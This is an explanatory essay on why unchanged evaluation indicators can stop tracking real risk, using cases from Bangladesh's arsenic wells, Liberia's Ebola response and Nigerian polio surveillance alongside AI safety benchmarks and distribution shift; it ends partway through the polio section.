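# Whether fixed evaluation indicators keep tracking real risk when conditions change quickly

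## What does it mean for an indicator to track risk?

In the 1970s UNICEF worked with Bangladesh's public health engineers to install tube-wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump, so that families could stop drinking pond water full of bacteria. By 1997 UNICEF reported that it had already passed its 2000 goal of giving 80% of the population access to "safe" water from tube-wells, ring-wells and taps. Nobody had tested the wells for arsenic when they were installed. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) estimates that 35 to 77 million of the country's 125 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water.

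An indicator is a quantity that people measure in place of something they don't measure directly. The share of people with a well, for example, is an indicator of the danger of falling ill from water. It was a sensible choice for the disease UNICEF had in mind. But where the groundwater contained arsenic, each new well reduced a family's risk of that disease while exposing them to arsenic, so the danger from arsenic rose along with the share of people who had wells.

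Risk here means the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, a definition that *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes from safety engineering. Neither factor can be seen in advance, so people in public health, aid work and, more recently, AI testing rely on indicators. An indicator tracks a risk if it changes with the risk closely enough for the decision someone wants to base on it.

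### From inputs to impact

Evaluators of aid programmes arrange what they could measure along a results chain. In the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the chain runs from inputs through activities (the process step below) to outputs, outcomes and impacts. *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide from INTRAC, a non-profit that advises aid organisations, illustrates the chain with a water project much like the one in Bangladesh. A company that trains a chatbot to respond safely to questions about self-harm goes through the same steps.

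| Step | Wells | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the resources | Money, pumps, drilling crews | Staff time, computing power, example conversations |
| Process: the work | Choosing sites, buying parts, digging | Training the model to refuse instructions and suggest help |
| Output: what the work delivers | Working wells, people with the skills to maintain them | A released model that refuses most requests in a test |
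| Outcome: the short- and medium-term effect | More people drink clean water | Fewer users obtain instructions |
| Impact: the lasting effect | Less illness, fewer deaths | Fewer injuries and deaths |

An output indicator counts what a programme delivers, such as wells dug or people reached. An outcome indicator measures what changed for the people concerned, such as deaths or illness, and here it includes the last two rows of the table. The same result can be an output from one perspective and an outcome from another. INTRAC points out that good eye operations are an output for the organisation that performs them and an outcome for the one that trained the surgeons. Similarly, a better refusal score may be an outcome for the team that wrote the training data, but for the person typing a question it is only a property of the product.

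Output indicators are popular because they measure things a team can fairly be credited or blamed for. The OECD notes that outputs are within the control of the team doing the work. But controlling an output does not give the team control over its effects, and INTRAC warns against assuming that a well-delivered product will bring about the desired change. *Measuring results of humanitarian action* (Altare, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) argues that humanitarian agencies depend heavily on process and output indicators, so they know what they distributed but little about whether it worked.

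Measuring at the far end of the chain can miss a risk for years, because impact arrives late. Smith and colleagues report that arsenic typically takes about ten years to produce skin lesions and more than twenty to produce cancers. For the first decade, a count of arsenic deaths would have looked about as reassuring as the count of wells. The amount of arsenic in the water people drank, in the middle of the chain, was the useful measurement.

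### Benchmarks, thresholds and deployment risk

In AI, the most common indicator is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare systems. A capability benchmark measures what a system can do, and a safety benchmark measures how often it behaves harmfully or refuses harmful requests. Either kind can serve as an indicator of deployment risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system in actual use. Deployment risk depends on who uses the system and how much they use it. Most of the difficulty comes from this dependence, because a fixed list of test questions contains no information about how many people will use the system or what they will intend to do with it.

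A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a decision changes. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models take on many more obligations. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this classification could become meaningless and create a false sense of security if nobody checks whether the benchmarks capture the risk.

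### Reliability and validity

An indicator is reliable when repeated measurements under similar conditions give similar results. If a laboratory tests a well for bacteria on Monday and again on Tuesday and finds none both times, that is some evidence that the test is reliable. Validity is a separate property, and its definitions differ. The OECD uses the term both for the soundness of an evaluation and for how accurately an instrument measures what its makers intend it to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues use the standard definition from educational testing, in which validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score for a given use.

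The difference matters because if validity belonged to the instrument alone, an instrument that nobody altered would stay valid. On the second definition, the laboratory's clean result can support the claim that a child is unlikely to catch a bacterial infection from this well this week without supporting the claim that the family can drink from it for thirty years. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some measurement theorists disagree with this view, but they quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The view has a clear advantage for a question about changing conditions because the conditions are part of what one has to justify.

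The framework starts with the claim and then identifies the evidence needed to support it. For example, a system might score well on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

- Someone might claim only that the system answers questions of this type accurately. That calls for content validity (the questions cover the relevant material) and, if the claim extends to other settings, external validity (the result carries over to them).
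- Someone might claim that the system would also do well on other scientific questions, such as a doctoral qualifying exam. Now the thing measured and the thing claimed differ, and one also needs criterion validity, meaning evidence that the score agrees with an accepted standard or forecasts the result of interest. The forecasting part is predictive validity, and Salaudeen and colleagues find no evidence of it in the paper that introduced GPQA.
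- Someone might claim that the system has a general ability to reason. Reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. This claim needs everything above plus construct validity (the score reflects reasoning and not, say, memorised facts) and attention to what happens when people act on the score, which the framework terms consequential validity.

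The score is the same in all three cases, but each successive claim goes further beyond what was measured and so needs more evidence.

Claims about deployment risk concern harm that has not happened yet, to people who were not in the test. Predictive validity therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to establish before the harm occurs. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a claim can lose its validity as the world changes or new uses appear, so a statement that an indicator is valid needs a date and a setting. They also conclude that a measurement can still have value even if it doesn't support a broad claim. For example, the well count in Bangladesh was probably still decent evidence of how many people had an alternative to pond water, even after chemists found the arsenic.

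### Level, ranking and threshold

People who say that an indicator tracks risk can mean different things. They may mean that it gets the level of risk right, so that a ministry drawing up a budget can estimate roughly how much harm to expect. They may mean that it ranks places or systems correctly from most to least dangerous, which is often enough for a company choosing between two AI models. Or they may mean that it crosses a threshold at the right moment, which an official needs in order to decide when to send help.

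An indicator can keep one of these and lose another. Suppose clinics in three towns report one case of a disease for every ten infections. Each town's hospital fills up at 300 infections, so the health ministry sends extra staff to any town that reports 30 cases in a week. Later, the clinics start to miss more patients and report one case for every twenty infections.

| Town | Reported cases | Infections, at ten per report | Infections, at twenty per report |
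|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 120 | 240 |
| Centre | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| South | 40 | 400 | 800 |

The ranking is still correct, but anyone who still multiplies reports by ten will get half the true number of infections. The threshold also now fails in Centre, where the hospital is over capacity and no staff arrive. The ranking stayed correct only because reporting worsened equally everywhere. If reporting had worsened only in South, to one report for every forty infections, its 400 infections would have produced 10 reports and it would have looked like the safest of the three.

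A threshold can also become wrong while the measured level stays accurate. If the hospital in North closes half its beds, a threshold of 30 reported cases warns too late there, even if the count is exact. Salaudeen and colleagues argue more generally that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim when the threshold doesn't fit the context or the consequences of mistakes.

People sometimes choose not to estimate an indicator's level precisely, because a classification is enough for some decisions. Altare and colleagues recommend lot quality assurance sampling for emergencies where staff can reach the population but have little money. This method uses small samples to classify an area's performance, without giving a precise estimate of, say, vaccination coverage.

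Yu and colleagues supply an AI example with real numbers. They took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused several kinds of harmful request on a safety benchmark, and adjusted them for how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Multiplying the share it didn't refuse by each category's prevalence (0.05% and 0.14% of queries) gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about 7 unrefused hateful or toxic ones. Both measures rank the categories in the same order, but the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points while exposure differs about sixfold.

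The ranking also fails for violence and extremism compared with sexual content. The model refused a smaller share of requests about violence and extremism (80.6% against 84.8%), but sexual requests are more than seven times as common (5.93% of queries against 0.79%), so the formula gives roughly 900 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for sexual content and 150 for violence. (These counts are recalculated from the paper's refusal rates and prevalences, because the frequencies it prints for these two categories do not follow from its own formula.) All of these figures measure exposure, not severity, and one answer about self-harm could easily matter more than many crude ones.

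### What people hold fixed, and why

"Fixed indicator" can mean several things, because an indicator has several parts and its owners can freeze some while changing others.

- The items are the separate things tested: the substances on a water laboratory's list, or the questions in a benchmark.
- The population, or denominator, is the group that the figure describes. Altare and colleagues define coverage as the share of people needing a service who receive it, and note that population estimates often take in internally displaced people late. If 8,000 of 10,000 pregnant women receive care and another 6,000 arrive who receive none, coverage drops from 80% to 50%, but anyone dividing by the old population will still report 80%.
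- The weights determine how much each item adds to the total. A raw refusal rate, as Yu and colleagues object, treats every category of harm as equally common.
- The scoring rule settles what counts as a success. In the scheme of Altare and colleagues, antenatal coverage counts women who report at least four visits with skilled staff, so a woman with three visits adds nothing. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on a binary result such as harmful or harmless, which hides differences in severity.
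- The threshold turns the number into a decision. Bangladesh permitted 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre of water, while the World Health Organization recommended at most 10. Smith and colleagues cite a 1998 survey that put about 21 million people above the national limit, and say that the stricter limit would roughly double that number.

How the data are collected also matters. A household survey and clinic records may cover different populations, and Altare and colleagues advise against directly comparing figures from the two, even when the indicator has the same name.

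The most obvious reason to keep indicators fixed is to make results comparable. If the questions change between two tests, nobody can tell whether the system improved or the test got easier. Humanitarian health gives an idea of what happens when indicators aren't kept fixed. Altare and colleagues found 800 distinct indicators in three decades of literature and agency documents, and only 10% of them appeared in more than one source.

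Accountability is another reason. The OECD defines a target as a value on an established indicator that a programme generally sets at the start and expects to reach by a specific time. Donors and the people the programme serves can hold it to that target only if the indicator means the same thing at the end as it did at the start.

Keeping an indicator fixed also protects against self-serving changes. The people who know a programme or an AI system best would be the first to notice that an indicator no longer tracks risk, but they are often the people a bad result would embarrass. If they can redefine "safe" halfway through, they can meet almost any target. A rule against changes prevents this, but it also prevents honest corrections, which outsiders can find hard to tell apart from self-serving ones. Adding arsenic to the definition of safe water would have been an honest correction, and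 it would have lowered the coverage figure that UNICEF reported in 1997.

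## How can an unchanged indicator stop tracking risk?

Risk comes from many situations at once, and an indicator usually covers only some of them, as they were when someone designed it. A chatbot company, for example, faces one level of risk from people asking for recipes and a very different one from programmers who let the system run commands on their computers. Call each of these a context of use, c. If w(c,t) is the share of all use that falls in context c at time t, and r(c,t) is the expected harm per use in that context, then the average risk per use is

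R(t) = Σ w(c,t) · r(c,t)

where Σ means adding up over all the contexts. The same formula works for a disease if the contexts are districts or age groups and w is each group's share of the population. R is an average, so a company that doubles its number of users doubles the total harm even if R stays the same.

An indicator has the same form, except that its designers settled the numbers in advance:

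I = Σ v(c) · m(c)

Here v(c) is the weight that the designers gave to context c, and m(c) is the harm per use that they measured there. A context they left out has a weight of zero. Subtracting I from R and rearranging gives

R(t) − I = Σ [w(c,t) − v(c)] · r(c,t) + Σ v(c) · [r(c,t) − m(c)]

The first sum is the error from wrong weights, and the second is the error from wrong measurements. Any error in the level of an unchanged indicator comes from at least one of these.

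Companies rerun their tests on new models, and health ministries collect new figures every week, so m changes from one reading to the next. But the procedure that produces m (the questions, the scoring rule, the clinics that report) stays the same. The second sum then grows whenever the gap between the procedure's results and the actual harm widens.

### An invented example: chat and agents

A company tests its model on thousands of chat conversations and finds that 0.1% end in a harmful failure. Customers can also use the model as an agent that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending emails or editing files. Agent tasks fail harmfully 2% of the time, but the test doesn't include any. These figures and the shares of use below are invented.

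| | Chat | Agent tasks | Test result | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% of use | 5% of use | 0.1% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195% |
| A year later | 60% of use | 40% of use | 0.1% | 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86% |

At launch the true rate is about twice the test result, which the company might tolerate. A year later it is 8.6 times the test result, although neither chat nor agent tasks have become more dangerous. The whole gap comes from the first sum in the formula.

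Adding agent tasks to the test would only partly solve this. If the company had included them at launch in proportion to their use, the result would have been 0.195%, which was correct then, but it would have stayed at 0.195% a year later even as use changed. Keeping the two results separate and weighting each by its current share of use would work better, but often only the company knows those shares.

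### Distribution shift and concept shift

The company in the example ran into distribution shift, which means that the mix of cases people met in practice came to differ from the mix in the test. Some machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly, for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the broad sense and distinguishes subpopulation shift, where the share of each category changes, from mechanism shift, where cases within a category start to look different.

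*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower sense and contrasts it with concept shift, a change in what counts as the thing measured or in how the measured signs relate to it. The paper's example is hate speech, whose targets, forms and meanings within particular communities keep changing while a fixed dataset doesn't. If a hostile group starts using a harmless-looking number as a code word, a model that repeats the number still passes last year's benchmark. The study is based on only five interviews with benchmark developers, but the distinction comes from earlier literature.

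In the formula, distribution shift changes w. Concept shift changes the relation between r and m while w stays the same, so it appears in the second sum. New weights can correct for distribution shift, as in the chat and agent example, but they cannot correct for concept shift, such as a new code word that the benchmark doesn't include.

It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened, because a change in the mix also changes what a sign implies. For example, a rapid test for an infection might find 90% of infected people and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people of whom half are infected, it flags 450 infected and 50 healthy people, so a positive result is right nine times out of ten. Among 1,000 people of whom only a tenth are infected, it flags 90 infected and 90 healthy people, so a positive result is right half the time. A doctor who saw only the positive results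 might conclude that the test had deteriorated or the disease had changed, when the only change is that fewer people are infected.

### Missing people and old denominators

Sometimes part of the population drops out of the measurement. In a hypothetical region, 90,000 people live in accessible towns with 1 death per 10,000 people per day, and 10,000 live in a besieged town with 10 deaths per 10,000 per day. That makes 19 deaths a day among 100,000 people, or 1.9 per 10,000. If survey teams can no longer enter the besieged town, they will count 9 deaths among 90,000 people and report a rate of 1.0. The reported rate falls by almost half even though the risk in every town is the same as before.

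The missing group's weight in the formula falls to zero, and the other weights increase to make up the difference. The problem is worse because people are not missing at random. The events that make a place dangerous, such as fighting or flooding, also tend to close its clinics and keep surveyors out. Polio surveillance has this weakness wherever health workers cannot reach the children, and COVID-19 case counts developed it as fewer people took laboratory tests.

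A related problem arises when the count of events is complete but the denominator is old. If N(now) people live in a place and officials still divide by N(old), then

recorded rate = true rate × N(now) / N(old)

If a camp's population register is out of date, the death rate calculated from it will be too high after people arrive and too low after they leave. For example, if a register lists 10,000 people but the camp has grown to 20,000, 20 deaths in a month will be reported as 2 per 1,000 when the true rate is 1. If the camp has instead shrunk to 5,000 and 10 people die, the reported rate will be 1 per 1,000 when the true rate is 2.

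Coverage behaves differently because its numerator counts people who received a service. In the earlier example of 10,000 pregnant women and 6,000 newcomers, the old denominator hid the fall in coverage because the newcomers received no care. If clinics had reached 80% of the newcomers too, 12,800 women would have received care, and dividing by the old 10,000 would have given a coverage of 128%. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the population figure would be obviously wrong. A smaller error, such as one that raised reported coverage from 80% to 90%, would probably be mistaken for a real improvement.

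### Scores at the ceiling

A test can also saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between systems. Li and colleagues list saturation among the threats to safety benchmarks.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers on a safety test of 300 prompts. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.99^300), one that fails on 0.1% about 74% of the time, and one that fails on 0.01% about 97% of the time. The perfect score is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 0.01%, even though the higher rate means ten times as many harmful answers. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the model would probably still get a perfect score.

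Once systems answer nearly every question on a capability benchmark correctly, the score no longer rises with further gains in ability or any danger those gains bring. Several well-known AI benchmarks have reached this point.

### When people adapt to the measure

The mechanisms so far don't require anyone to react to the indicator, but people do react once money, reputation or permission to operate depends on it.

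The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the trouble that followed when the UK's monetary authorities adopted a new approach in 1971. When he first presented the work, at a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is known as Goodhart's law. He later wrote, in a recollection reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), that he intended the remark as a humorous, throwaway line.

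Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 might have weakened the predictive relationships anyway, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities officials had chosen as targets. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that targeting was to blame, because officials presumably chose relationships that had looked unusually steady, and some of those would have looked worse later by chance alone.

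In *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) argues that the regularities the law describes are real, not coincidences in the data, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were gathered. Using a regularity for control changes those institutions, or at least how people behave within them.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more its use distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The corruption and the distortion affect different terms of the formula.

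- Corrupting the figure changes m and leaves r alone. In an American experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught schoolchildren who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much the children's test scores improved. They taught the answers to specific questions from the final test. The scores rose, but they no longer showed how much the children had learned.
- Distorting the activity changes r itself. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to a pile of unsolved burglaries, including some that he probably hadn't committed. The statistics improved, while the courts rewarded the people who confessed to the most crimes and the police had less reason to look for the real culprits.

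AI developers can adapt in the same way. Salaudeen and colleagues warn in *Measurement to Meaning* that further training towards a poorly chosen benchmark may amount to teaching to the test. Li and colleagues point out that once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the text that developers collect to train new models. This contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score even if the developer didn't intend it.

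### Errors in the other direction

An unchanged indicator can also make things look riskier than they are, because the gap in the formula can be negative. If the company in the example had given agent tasks 5% of the weight in its test and then withdrew its agent product, the true failure rate would fall to 0.1% while the test would still show 0.195%. Concept shift can have the same effect. For example, a benchmark may penalise a model for explaining how to exploit a software flaw that everyone has since repaired. Adaptation can also make a situation look worse than it is, for instance when a contractor paid for improvement arranges for pupils to do badly on the first test.

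When an indicator overstates a risk, agencies send staff and money to the wrong place, companies withhold useful products, and people who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next one.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a correct total is fairly weak evidence that the parts are correct. Suppose agent tasks grow to 40% of use while their failure rate drops from 2% to about 0.34%. The true overall rate is then 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 0.34%, or roughly 0.195%, which matches the estimate from the test with the 5% weight. But the test's agent weight and agent failure rate are both badly out of date, and a further change in either agent use or the true failure rate would make the estimate wrong again.

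### What more data can and cannot cure

More data reduce random error but not the gap between the chat failure rate and the rate across all use, because the formula for that gap doesn't include sample size. If the company runs its chat test on 10,000 conversations and finds 10 failures, a rough 95% confidence interval for the chat failure rate is 0.04% to 0.16%. With a million conversations and 1,000 failures, the interval narrows to about 0.094% to 0.106%, but the true rate across all use is still 0.86%.

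What matters is whether the additional data come from the old procedure or contain information about what changed.

| What changed | Does more data from the old procedure help? | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | No | Current shares of use and a separate result for each context |
| The link between sign and harm | No | New cases in which someone records both the sign and the harm |
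| Who is in the measurement | No | Information about the missing people from another source |
| The size of the population | No | A new population estimate |
| Scores have reached the ceiling | Sometimes | More items if failures are rare, harder items if the test is too easy |
| People have adapted to the measure | No | Items they have not seen, or results that nobody has a reason to influence |

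Adding prompts can help only with the ceiling, because that problem is partly due to random error. With 30,000 prompts instead of 300, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would produce about 30 failures and one that fails 0.01% of the time about 3, which is enough to tell them apart. But adding questions of the same difficulty to a capability benchmark that is easy for every system would only produce more perfect scores.

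More varied data don't necessarily help either when the link between an indicator and risk changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. If the shortcut works equally well in every setting the data come from, its instability can't be detected from those data. Detecting it requires data from at least one setting where the shortcut behaves differently.

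### Does accuracy on a familiar test carry over to new settings?

The best evidence that fixed tests can remain useful after conditions change comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested each one on new examples from the source of its training data and on examples from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes stretched so that differences near 0% and 100% stay visible.

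For most of the changes they tried, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models tested on a standard set of small photographs and a later re-creation of it. It accounted for 98.4% across 162 models that learned from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and then classified images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy usually dropped in the new setting, often by a lot, so the familiar test usually overstated it. But the familiar test ranked the models almost perfectly, so someone who only wanted to pick the best one could have relied on it.

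One exception was the task of finding tumours in images of breast cancer tissue. The new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's scores over ten training runs.

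Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the straight lines are less reassuring than they look because models can rely on spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that stop working in a new setting. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays, many of which showed the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on any set of X-rays in which treated patients are common, but it will miss untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

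Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a new setting exposes a model's reliance on such a shortcut, and show that the straight line disappears when they hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the shortcut's correlation with the right answer must reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. In the X-ray example, a hospital where few of the patients with collapsed lungs have a tube yet would probably meet this condition. A second hospital with the same habits would not, even if its patients and machines were very different in other ways. Most of the leading test sets that Salaudeen and colleagues checked still showed the straight line. They take this to mean that most of these test sets don't contain the kind of change they are supposed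 to test for, and suggest looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, to build better ones.

If shortcuts rarely fail in test sets collected from real hospitals and real cameras, they may rarely fail in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures that average accuracy on such test sets could hide. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which images from the new setting each model classified correctly. They then used a search procedure to select the images on which models with higher accuracy in the familiar setting tended to do worse. To guard against a chance result, they used one group of models to select the images and a separate group to check the pattern.

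For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on the familiar test and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that scored better on the familiar test tended to do worse. The overall average hid this reversal, and random subsets didn't reveal it because they kept the full set's strong positive correlation. The hidden groups made some medical sense, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

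A change in the mix of patients can reverse the ranking of two models even if neither model changes. In an invented example, model A is right for 95% of ordinary patients and 60% of patients with a pleural condition, while model B is right for 90% and 80%. If one patient in ten has a pleural condition, A is ahead overall by 91.5% to 89%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have one, B is ahead by 85% to 77.5%.

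Salaudeen and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation on about half of a set of online comments, but on only 6% of a set of sketches. Because they searched for the worst subsets, their results show that such groups exist, but not how often a hospital would serve a population made up mainly of them.

They also tried models that learn from images and text together and can classify images without special training. Among these, models that were more accurate on familiar images were also more accurate on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets in training, or both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. How far the straight lines or the exceptions apply to today's general-purpose chatbots is therefore rather uncertain.

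## What did fixed indicators miss in humanitarian emergencies?

Conditions in a humanitarian emergency can change faster than agencies can build a clinic or carry out a survey. Liberia's 2014 Ebola plan was out of date before builders had finished most of the construction.

### Treatment beds in Liberia

Ebola spreads through contact with the bodily fluids of people who are sick or have died of it. Treatment units isolate patients, so more beds should mean fewer infections. The World Health Organization (WHO) and Liberia's health ministry set an initial target of 2,400 beds, and the United States promised to build 17 units with up to 1,700 beds. Early forecasts put cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone at up to 1.4 million by January 2015 if nobody intervened effectively.

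Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia*, compared the timing of the response with the course of the epidemic. They used the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

| Date in 2014 | Treatment beds open | The epidemic |
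|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Fewer than 100 | Growing |
| 1 September | About 280 to 310 | Growing |
| 21 September | At least 400 | Just past the peak in weekly cases; new beds fill at once |
| 24 September | | Reproduction number falls below 1 |
| End of October | Almost 700 | Units in Monrovia, the capital, about half full |
| 1 December | Nearly 800 | Fewer than 20% of beds occupied |

Until late September, the number of beds was a sensible indicator because patients filled each new unit beyond its capacity, and others stayed at home, where they could infect their families. After that, the number of beds kept rising, but each extra bed did much less to reduce the risk. By 1 December, fewer than 160 patients were in treatment beds across the country, and builders were still working on more units.

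The American units came last. Stars and Stripes (2015), citing the New York Times, reports that the 11 units built by the US military treated 28 patients in total and that nine never received any. All but one opened after 22 December. The number of units built rose steadily, but it had almost no connection with the number of people protected.

It is harder to know what stopped the epidemic, but Kirsch and colleagues think it was mainly changes in behaviour. In a July 2014 survey of 3,466 Liberians, 84% did not believe that Ebola existed in the country. By the end of September, 98% of people surveyed in five counties believed it was real. The two surveys covered different groups, so the change may have been smaller than these figures suggest. The timing still fits their explanation, because the reproduction number began to fall in mid-August, before any American unit had even been proposed.

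Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone cannot show which measure worked, and they think the units opened in Monrovia in August and September probably helped. Other researchers have used models to argue that beds made a much bigger difference, but Kirsch's team replies that these models overstate how many beds were available and in use. Some of the team also helped lead the Liberian response, which gave them a reason to favour explanations based on local leadership. That doesn't change the dates, which are enough to rule out the late units as a cause of the turn.

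### Was the bed target reasonable?

Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the Ebola response at the US Agency for International Development, defended the decision. He told the New York Times that there was no template for an epidemic of this kind, and that models and past outbreaks had suggested that enough beds would end it. He compared the units to fire stations, which a city needs before anyone knows where a fire will start. Tolbert Nyenswah, who led Liberia's response and co-wrote the Kirsch study, said the Americans had built what Liberia asked for, according to GBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster.

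There is a good case for the September decision to build the Ebola treatment units. President Obama announced them on 16 September, when weekly cases were around their highest and the existing units were overflowing. One model projected about 27,000 reported deaths by 15 December in the county that includes Monrovia. Liberia as a whole had 3,359 by then, 88% fewer. The projection assumed no further intervention, so the lower figure doesn't prove that it was unreasonable at the time.

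The defence is weaker for the later months. The health ministry's dashboard for 31 October showed half-empty units in Monrovia, so officials had a better indicator than the bed count seven weeks before most of the American units opened. Francis Kateh, who helped lead the Liberian response, told the New York Times he had known that most of the units under construction might never receive a patient, but that "you couldn't put a stop to that process". Spare beds are a useful precaution, but by December Liberia already had more than 600 empty ones. The ministry eventually cut its plan to 1,333 beds.

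### Contacts and burials

Other measures of the Ebola response had similar problems. Contact tracers list the people whom a patient may have infected and check on them for 21 days. In Liberia, the number of contacts under daily observation rose from 30 in April to 4,199 by mid-September and nearly 7,000 by 1 November. From these figures, it looked as if contact tracing was catching up with the disease.

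Kirsch and colleagues found much less reassuring figures behind this total. Tracers were listing three contacts per case when seven were expected, and in October the ministry reported that only 40% of contacts were under active surveillance. Some counties also reported the same number for weeks. A more useful measure is the share of new patients who were on a tracer's list before they fell ill. In February 2015, when there were far fewer cases, one new patient in seven had been listed.

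The bodies of people who die of Ebola are highly infectious. By 24 October, burial teams were safely burying 90% of reported bodies within 48 hours, but some families hid bodies because they distrusted the teams or objected to cremation. The indicator covered only reported bodies, so it could have stayed at 90% even if more families hid them. For example, if families reported 100 deaths and hid 50, teams that buried 90 in time would score 90%, although they had buried only 60% of the dead in time.

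### Polio surveillance in Borno

Polio surveillance in Nigeria had the same weakness for years. Only about one in 200 infections with the type 1 virus causes paralysis, so health workers cannot count infections directly. They look for every child with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness that leaves the limbs limp, and send stool samples to a laboratory. Other illnesses also cause it, so health workers who search properly should find cases even where there is no polio.

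The polio programme uses two indicators to measure how well it is searching for cases. One is the non-polio paralysis rate, the yearly number of paralysis cases not caused by polio per 100,000 children under 15. The international minimum is 2, and Nigeria later adopted a target of 3. The other is the share of paralysed children from whom health workers collect two adequate stool samples. Its target is 80%.

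In 2016 the north-eastern Nigerian state of Borno reported a rate of 27.0 and adequate samples from 95% of children, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Bolu, Nnadi and colleagues, 2018). Wild poliovirus paralysed four children there in July and August of that year. Nigeria had not reported a case for two years, and the WHO had removed it from the list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015.

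The virus came from within the country. Poliovirus accumulates genetic changes as it spreads, so laboratories can estimate how long a strain has been circulating undetected. A difference of 1.5% or more in one gene from the closest known relative indicates that the strain went undetected for a long time. Maes, Diop and colleagues report in *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* that three of the four viruses differed by at least that much.

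Sources give different years for when the ancestors of these viruses were last detected. In *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) report that the closest relative was last identified in Borno in 2013. The WHO published another version of the article on the same day, *Continued endemic wild poliovirus transmission in security-compromised areas* (Nnadi and colleagues, 2017), which gives 2011 in the opening and 2013 later on. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* gives 2012. On any of these dates, the virus had spread undetected for roughly three years or more.

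### What the indicators showed before 2016

The 2016 figures cannot show whether the indicators failed, because Borno had already intensified its search for paralysis cases. In March of that year, a sewage sample contained a vaccine-derived virus, a strain that develops from the weakened virus in oral vaccine. Nnadi and colleagues attribute the rise in reported paralysis cases, from 354 in 2015 to 614 in 2016, to the search that followed and to better access to some areas.

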